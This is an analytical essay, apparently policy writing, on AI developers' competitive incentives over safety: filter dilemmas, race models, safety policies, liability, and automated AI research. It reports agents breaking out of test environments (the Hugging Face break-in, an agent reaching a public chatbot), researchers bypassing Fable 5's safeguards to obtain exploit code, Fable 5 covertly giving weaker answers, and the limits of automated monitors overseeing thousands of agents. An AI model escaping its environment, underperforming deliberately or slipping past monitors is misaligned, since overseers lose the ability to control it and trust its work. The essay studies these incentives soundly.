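A earns $10 million more by loosening, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both loosen, and each ends up with $40 million instead of $100 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out everyone who would suffer in an epidemic.

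Loosening is profitable here because the business it wins ($40 million) is larger than the developer's own expected loss from it ($30 million). If trusted access already gives vetted customers what they need, and they account for three quarters of the contested business, loosening wins only $10 million and isn't worth it. A common rule with a fine of $15 million a year would also deter loosening, and both developers should want it, since it leaves each with $100 million. Reputation acts like a fine if hospitals and governments avoid a developer they consider careless.

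Repeated competition also makes developers more likely to stay strict. Suppose two developers face the same choice every year, and each stays strict until the other loosens, then loosens for good. The developer that loosens first gains $10 million a year until its competitor notices, and afterwards earns $60 million a year less than if both had stayed strict. Loosening first is therefore a bad choice unless the developer expects the competition to end before its competitor reacts.

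Under this arrangement, a developer can mistake a competitor's more accurate filter for a looser one and retaliate, which harms both although neither did anything wrong. Independent tests that measure both kinds of error, like SecureBio's, make this mistake less likely.

### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a harsher competition, in which only the first team to build a very powerful AI gets the prize. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − safety.

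A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins safely if *e* is 0, and considers a competitor's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. If one of *n* equally safe teams cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*, and each extra victory is worth *e* × safety to it. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous by *x* in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

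safety = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

with a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If the two teams disliked each other half as much, they would choose full safety.

The race also becomes more dangerous if the teams can see each other's skill. If two teams are bitter enemies, the one behind will give up all safety to catch up, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no greater than its lead. The lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A developer benefits from knowing how careful its competitors are, as in the repeated game, but it can become less careful if it knows how close they are.

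This model fits decisions about training better than decisions about filters. A pause in training gives competitors time to catch up, whereas a biology filter mostly reduces the developer's sales. Being the first to answer questions about toxins will not let any developer dominate biology.

People in experiments seem to respond to competition in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind helped drive unsafe choices, which a taste for risk alone didn't explain. Participants bore the risk from their own unsafe choices, and *To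 regulate or not* (2019), a theoretical model of the same kind of race, assumes that developers do too. An AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, so it would be more tempted to make unsafe choices.

One objection is that the dilemma may not exist. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual argument for racing is structured as a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs. It argues that people overestimate the prize and underestimate the danger, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the game above, if every loosened filter cost each developer $50 million instead of $30 million, a developer that loosened alone would earn $90 million, so it would earn more by staying strict. But this works only if the developers agree about the danger. If one of them still believes the figure is $30 million, it will loosen, and the other will lose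 customers to it.

### Safety policies that mention competitors

Both OpenAI and Anthropic address this problem in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI announced this version, it said that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

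The reasoning is presumably that a filter does little good if attackers can get the same help from another company. This holds for one developer at a time, but if every developer stays only slightly stricter than the least careful one, that developer sets the standard for all of them. Some open-weight models already answer openly harmful biology questions, so OpenAI could probably argue before long that the first condition has been permanently met. It doesn't appear to have done so. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because competitors would then know, without guessing, that OpenAI had accepted more risk. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so the clause may change.

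Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model that had crossed a danger threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. It had also promised not to train models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version dropped that unilateral promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, in effect since 8 July) says the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic concedes that the situation it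 fears has not yet arisen.

For models capable enough to automate most AI research, Anthropic's commitments under the policy depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards, and delay if necessary. The policy requires no delay if a close competitor is careless, which is the case that matters most in the game.

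The policy leaves less room to loosen the biology filter. Whatever other companies do, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections against known biological weapons, including classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. It could still reduce false positives by making the filter more accurate, but it might not be able to do so by letting more attackers through. The promise is weaker for models that could help design new weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry be able to show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past those models' safeguards reliably. Anthropic itself promises only to cover more subjects with protections at least as strong as the existing ones.

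In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. That seems right, though a promise can also make a company more likely to act well, because breaking it is embarrassing. Dropping the promise made it less embarrassing for Anthropic not to pause, even if its intentions stayed the same.

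### What happened to AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 is an earlier case of a developer restricting a valuable scientific system and then giving way. When the company described the program in *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the code. Scientists could use a website instead, but it had a small daily quota and couldn't predict how a protein would bind to most new drug molecules.

More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, arguing that they couldn't check or build on a result without the code. Within days, Google DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. By September, the Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had released their own versions of the program. Google DeepMind kept its promise in November, and that month a team at MIT released another version that companies as well as academics could use.

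Google DeepMind's restrictions fit a commercial motive better than a safety one, though the company had mentioned safety and said it had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity and other fields. A website that can't handle new drug molecules and a licence that forbids commercial use both protect Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, from competitors in drug discovery. Somebody planning an attack would ignore the licence. Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at DeepMind, told *Nature* in May that the company was trying to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's business.

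The company had promised the release before the copies appeared, so they didn't cause its change of mind. But they made the promise easier to keep, since by November withholding the code would have protected very little. Scientists pay little, but their protest was apparently enough to change the company's mind when its main reason for the restriction was money. Protest would probably have less effect on a restriction meant to prevent an epidemic. Frontier language models are also far more expensive to copy than AlphaFold 3, so competitors take longer to make a restriction pointless.

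### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A government can impose immediate losses on a company whose model has a weak safeguard. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls to both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

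The reason concerned cybersecurity, not biology. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

Zvi complained in *AI #173* that the government was demanding the impossible, because a model that can write secure code necessarily understands attacks. Anthropic's partial fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

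Judging from its later figures, Anthropic was earning roughly $130 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that, its 19 days off the market cost the company up to $250 million, depending on how much customers spent on other Claude models in the meantime. By the earlier estimates, that is two to four times what the biology filter might cost over the same period if biologists and chemists had to use Opus. A developer that takes the June episode into account will expect a missed dangerous request to cost more, and will accept more false positives to avoid one.

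But on Anthropic's account, the penalty was only loosely connected to danger, because competing models that could do the same things stayed on sale. Penalizing one developer sends some of its customers to others, including any with weaker safeguards. It also gives developers a reason to fear outside testing, since a report by another company's researchers led to the penalty. Anthropic has asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", which would avoid the first problem.

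Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Officials can then test the safeguards before release, when weaknesses are easier to fix. Five weeks after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic loosened its biology filter, so the cybersecurity scare did not stop it from changing safeguards in another field.

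### Pauses after the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this incident, and evidence that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber risk, as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept many research projects paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

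These measures cost money and take time. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's most capable training runs now require a form of monitoring that increases the computing they need by about 20%. This would add $100 million to a run that would otherwise cost $500 million (an invented figure).

OpenAI paused training again in September, after another agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. Giving up sales of a finished model is much better evidence of caution than a policy document, though OpenAI also had reason to fear lawsuits and regulation if another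 agent escaped.

The pauses show that an incident can outweigh commercial pressure, at least for some months. The new safeguards mostly limit what agents can do without supervision, and they don't require a stricter biology filter. But they may affect automated research, because an agent that can't reach the internet during training gets less practice at looking things up, and monitoring makes each run more expensive.

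In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy didn't require the delay and that the company said its decision was unrelated to any incident. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half of its lead.

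Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei announced it, although they were also recovering from a fall the week before. He proposed new laws at the same time, so he may have delayed partly to persuade Congress that he meant them, though doing so still set the company back six weeks.

### Lawsuits and insurance

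In the earlier example of a strict and a loose filter, the strict filter became the better choice for the developer once each extra missed request cost it more than about $4,000. That is 0.4% of the $1 million in expected harm to the world, so courts could change the decision by making the developer pay for a very small share of that harm.

Even that small share isn't certain, because somebody would have to trace an epidemic to an attacker, show that the attacker used a particular model, and convince a court that the developer was responsible for another person's crime. If this succeeds one time in ten and the developer then pays in full, the expected cost is $100,000 per missed request, and the strict filter is easily worth it. But if the chance that a missed request causes an epidemic is 100 times smaller, the cost falls to $1,000, and the loose filter is more profitable again.

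A company also can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic is worth on the order of $1 trillion, so its shareholders have more to lose from a lawsuit than those of a small start-up. But if an epidemic did $10 trillion of damage, other people would still bear at least nine tenths of it.

Insurance could help by turning a remote risk into an annual premium. An insurer that charged less for a model with a better filter would give the developer a reason to improve the filter every year, even if no attack ever happened. That market barely exists for catastrophes. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Liability already changes the developer's financial calculations a little, though nobody can estimate well by how much,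 and insurance hardly changes them.

### What the laws change

The American state laws mainly govern what developers publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, about what Anthropic was earning every seven minutes in October. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a similar limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In June 2026 Amodei described these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. He said that Anthropic had supported all three but that it was time for binding rules like those for aircraft.

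Fines of this size hardly affect the choice between a strict filter and a loose one. The laws can still have an indirect effect, because a developer that weakens its published framework has to do so publicly. In the repeated game, this means competitors notice sooner. Developers may also promise less in their frameworks, because they have to follow what they publish.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause about competitors, covers practices that may go beyond the law. This separation keeps some of the company's promises out of the document it wrote for regulators, though it may just be a way to organize the material.

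The European Union's AI Act changes developers' financial incentives more. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk of a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. At October's pace of $80 billion a year, 3% of Anthropic's revenue would be $2.4 billion, about as much as the company might lose in a year if every biologist and chemist stopped using its models. Whether this keeps filters strict depends on how likely the Commission is to impose such a fine. If Anthropic put the chance at 1% a year, the expected cost would be only $24 million a year.

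The United Kingdom has no comparable law, so its AI Biosecurity Lab probably can't make a weak filter expensive by itself. Measurements from a public laboratory could still matter, because how strict a filter should be depends on how much the model helps an attacker, and developers currently supply most of the evidence on that. A developer would find it hard to defend a loose filter in court if the lab had found that the model helps attackers a lot, but could justify loosening the filter if the lab had found that it helps them little.

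### Who would check a common rule?

On 30 November 2026, both companies asked for rules that would end the dilemma. Amodei wants the US government to be able to halt the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

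These requests are consistent with the game, in which each developer would rather have a rule for everyone than be careful alone. They would also suit companies that expect to meet the standards more easily than smaller competitors. OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits.

Measurement is another difficulty. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check.

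A common rule for biology filters would be easier to check, because a regulator could use tests like SecureBio's. The regulator could set a minimum detection rate without limiting how many harmless questions a developer answers, so developers could still compete for biologists by making their filters more accurate. It would have to keep the test prompts secret and replace them often, or developers would train their filters to recognise the test.

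## AI developers as their own customers

A common rule for biology filters would leave out AI developers, who are themselves an important group of users. They now rely heavily on their own models for AI research, meaning designing, training and testing the next model.

When Anthropic's researchers ask Claude to run a training experiment, Anthropic doesn't have to find a buyer, agree on a price or wait for a regulator to approve the result. It also keeps most of the benefit. A developer that helps a drug company find a molecule is paid for the tokens, but if it improves its own next model, it can sell the improvement to every customer.

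According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. The computing costs less than this to provide, but OpenAI could have sold it to somebody else.

Filters made for the public don't bind a developer's use of its own models, so the restrictions that matter here are limits on what an agent can do without supervision. These limits cover which machines the agent can reach, what checks its actions, and when a person has to approve them.

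### How much of the work the models do

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic reviewed Slack messages and other internal records and concluded that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which would also require the system to find the problem and deploy the solution by itself.

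The rise is steep, but the index doesn't show how much the work matters, and Claude's share can grow without Claude taking over any work from people. As an invented example, suppose a team does 100 tasks a month and Claude leads one of them. If Claude then takes on 34 extra tasks that nobody would have done otherwise, it leads 35 out of 134, or 26%, while people still do the other 99. The real increase probably includes both replacement and extra work. Anthropic also did the grading itself, using records that outsiders can't read.

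OpenAI uses a different measure. On 6 September 2026 it said it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it produces, so the ratio measures how much work OpenAI delegates to agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading it as the number of researchers replaced.

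The rate of human intervention is more informative. Among agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. If agents need help at a steady rate, fewer than about one in 16 successful three-day tasks would need no intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition of an intern includes human direction, but it shows how much direction the intern still needs. The true intervention rate could be higher, because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which are probably the more open-ended ones.

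OpenAI's agents also did very little high-level planning. They were much more useful for fixing things. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle a whole research question with almost no help. They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

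For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and rented processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day to six days, and asked for a more readable draft. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

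The agents' main problem was judgment. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those the original researchers had started with, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. Because they tried the most ambitious idea first, they ended up settling for the least interesting one. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Neither agent used even half its budget for running the model.

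The agents also received plenty of criticism from AI reviewing tools, including many of the faults that the human experts later found, but responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. This suggests that models can judge research better than they can do it. If so, a developer could use an AI reviewer as a verifier and train models to write papers that pass. But the test can't show whether such a reviewer would be any good. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and since both papers were bad, a program that rejected everything would have done just as well.

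Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But some of the faults are objective. Both papers broke the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. When the team gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, it made most of the same mistakes, though it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

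The companies' figures and this test are compatible. An agent can save a researcher a lot of time on a well-defined task if the researcher notices when it goes wrong, even if the agent can't decide which experiments are worth running.

### When the loop sustains itself

Even an agent with poor judgment can speed up AI research, which produces better agents that speed it up further. People often call this recursive self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback would have to be for AI research to keep accelerating without extra people or chips.

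Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing. A higher *A* affects further progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes models more capable, so they can do more of the searching. Progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in *A* directly changes the pace of new improvements, *c* is the percentage by which it raises the models' capability, and *b* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capability raises that pace. The sum has to exceed 1 because, when *A* is 1% larger, it takes 1% more improvement each year just to keep growing at the same rate. In traditional industries *a* alone is well below 1, since the easy ideas go first.

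Full automation might not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such an explosion would follow from a machine cleverer than people, because it could design better machines. In this model, the explosion does not happen if improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

To use data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into

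*r* × *g* × *p* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth of *A* divided by the growth of research effort. Both are estimated to have been tripling every year, so *r* is about 1. The third factor, *p*, is the number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's index of general capability when its effective computing grows 2.7-fold, through more chips or better algorithms. Judging from the data, *p* appears to be about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself only if *g*, the gain in research effort from one more point of capability, is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

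The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers. In a survey for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

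At 9% a point, the product in the condition is about 0.56. An improvement from outside the loop then leads to further improvements, each a little over half the size of the one before, until the effect dies out. AI still speeds up progress in this case, but people and chips have to keep it going.

The estimate is fragile, mainly because there is almost no direct evidence on *g*. The fourfold figure is probably much too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain is only about 4% per point. But *r* could be too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The loop would then already sustain itself at the fourfold gain, though not at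 the twofold one.

The gain per point has also been rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% figure is unlikely to still be right a year from now.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose the cost of training splits evenly between two processes and AI can improve only one. If the cost of that one fell to zero, training would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Progress would speed up at first and then stall. Experiments could also slow progress, because they need computing as well as ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released.

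Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Agents might become excellent at making training cheaper but stay poor at choosing a research direction, much like the agents that wrote the rejected papers. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

In a second loop, better models bring in more sales revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop but leave it out of their estimate, partly because they expect it to be slower. A drug company's subscription therefore also pays for a small amount of AI research.

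### What Anthropic told investors

A developer has a reason to want the loop even if the loop doesn't sustain itself. If Claude makes Anthropic's researchers even slightly faster than OpenAI's, that lead could grow with each model.

According to Zvi's reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. In his paraphrase, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so the claim may not be a forecast. Still, it's a striking thing to tell prospective investors, and it makes automated AI research much more important to the company than its sales to biologists.

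The pressure to automate faster comes mainly from competitors and computing bills. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Zvi's count, or ten years of revenue at October's pace. Ordinary shareholders can't order it to speed up, because the founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. Zvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow AI development unilaterally, although it did delay a training run on its own a few weeks later.

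### Fable 5's hidden limits

Some of an AI developer's customers build competing models, so helping them with AI research has a downside that helping a biologist doesn't. Users can see when Anthropic's Fable 5 hands a biology question to an older model. But when Fable was released in June 2026, it also had a restriction that users couldn't see, which Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that if Fable detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, it would deliberately give a weaker answer without telling the user.

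Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said the restriction would avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Researchers were furious within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, pointed out that the policy would also hurt people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

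The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it kept the restriction. It warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. The secrecy had probably made the limits harder to get around, because a user who doesn't know about a block has no reason to rephrase the question. But it also meant a scientist could publish a comparison of models without knowing that Fable's answers had been limited.

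This restriction served Anthropic's commercial interests. If 0.03% of traffic brought in 0.03% of revenue, it would be worth about $24 million a year at October's pace, compared with more than $1 billion for the biology filter by the earlier rough estimate. Many of the people the restriction slowed down were also potential competitors. Anthropic's safety argument is reasonable too, since it can monitor its own agents but not those of a company that breaks its terms. Either motive would justify the same rule, so the rule is not evidence of which mattered more.

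Fable has a filter against distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. Anthropic argues that models trained this way could spread strong capabilities without adequate safeguards. The filter also protects the product Anthropic sells.

One way to distinguish the motives would be to see whether Anthropic lifts its limits for researchers who don't compete with it. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because of the limits on AI research, and in August they were still trying to get access. Without access, outsiders have to measure automated AI research with weaker models than the ones developers use.

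### Thirty thousand agents

AI developers have a commercial incentive to put fewer limits on the models they use internally. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. Any rule that requires a person to approve something therefore slows down work on the next model.

Anthropic's staff already cannot approve every step its AI agents take. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform, nearly six for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. They made more than a billion decisions that month. If each approval took ten seconds, Anthropic would need about 17,000 people approving decisions full-time.

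It uses automatic monitors instead. One checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month, but that doesn't show how many bad actions it missed. Another monitor reads the transcripts afterwards. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these go to a person. The employees who start the agents presumably look at the results as well.

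If the number of agents doubles and the number of people stays the same, each agent gets half as much human attention. Anthropic can therefore end up with less human supervision of each agent without deciding to reduce it.

Developers have several reasons of their own to resist this. One is that unsupervised agents waste computing power, as the two rejected papers show, so for now a person who steps in at the right moment usually saves more money than they cost. This reason will weaken as agents improve.

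Accidents are a more lasting reason. An agent that misbehaves inside a developer's own systems damages the developer first, unlike an epidemic. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its training depended on after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

A developer also has to trust the models it builds with the help of earlier ones. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and can't assume safety work will keep up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules around the time the company announced its research intern.

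These concerns do affect how the companies use their computing power. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research went to safety, as did 12% of the computing for research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. At least some of the benefit of automation is therefore going into safety.

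Restricting one model may hurt a developer less than it seems to. On 7 August OpenAI confined its strongest model, Astra, to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. A developer that can reassign processors like this will find a restriction easier to accept. The restriction also slows research as a whole less.

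It is harder to know when stronger limits are due, because Anthropic judges for itself whether its models can automate most AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed Anthropic's February report on this risk and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered very weak evidence because of its size and wording. METR also objected that the report's argument didn't account for how much models could speed up research before fully automating it.

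Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has since said it will place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its employees. The evaluators could check things that a published index can't show. For instance, if people step in less often next year, the evaluators could check whether the agents need less help or nobody has time to watch them.

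## How much automated research speeds up progress

AI developers can do nearly all of their research on computers. Most other scientists also need laboratories, patients or telescopes, and AI speeds up that part of their work much less. To estimate how much faster science could go, we need to know how much progress extra research effort produces and how much of the work stays slow.

### From effort to ideas

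The equation that Agrawal and colleagues use for new knowledge, *ω* × *A* × *S*, is a simple version of what economists call the ideas production function. A more general version is

new ideas per year = *ω* × *A*^φ × *S*^λ

As before, *A* is the stock of knowledge and *ω* is the productivity of research, but *S* now counts research effort by machines as well as people. The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps produce more, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. In the simple version, both exponents are 1, so twice the effort produces twice as many new ideas.

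If λ is below 1, research effort has diminishing returns, because teams sometimes duplicate each other's work and scientists tend to start with the most promising projects. If λ is 0.5, for example, ten times the effort yields 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as many new ideas a year, and a hundred times the effort yields ten times as many.

Returns may diminish faster from adding copies of one model than from adding people, because the copies produce similar ideas. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker quotes Andrej Karpathy's October 2025 complaint that a model asked ten times for its thoughts on a book chapter gives much the same answer each time. Developers can make agents more varied by giving them different instructions, but a million copies are still probably worth much less than a million different scientists.

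If φ is below 1, the same effort adds a smaller percentage to knowledge as the stock grows, which is what economists usually mean by ideas getting harder to find. Suppose φ is 0 and knowledge grows by 2% a year. If AI then makes research 3.2 times as productive, growth rises to 6.3%. After 16 years the stock has doubled, so the same number of new ideas a year adds only 3.2% to it. After another 32 years growth is down to 1.6%, lower than before AI arrived, unless research effort has kept rising.

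Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity, measured this way, had been falling across a range of fields. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this measure is demanding. In semiconductors, each scientist may well add more new knowledge than before, even though it is a smaller percentage of existing knowledge.

### Why the slow steps matter so much

Suppose 80% of a project's time goes on tasks that AI makes ten times faster, and the other 20% goes on laboratory work that takes as long as before. The project now takes 0.8/10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of its former time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the laboratory work would still take 20% of the original time, so the project could go at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

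Making the AI a hundred times faster than a person, instead of ten times, would raise the overall speedup from 3.6 times to only 4.8 times. Having the AI also do half of the laboratory work, still at ten times human speed, would raise the speedup to 5.3 times. A model that can do more kinds of tasks is therefore often worth more than one that does the same tasks better.

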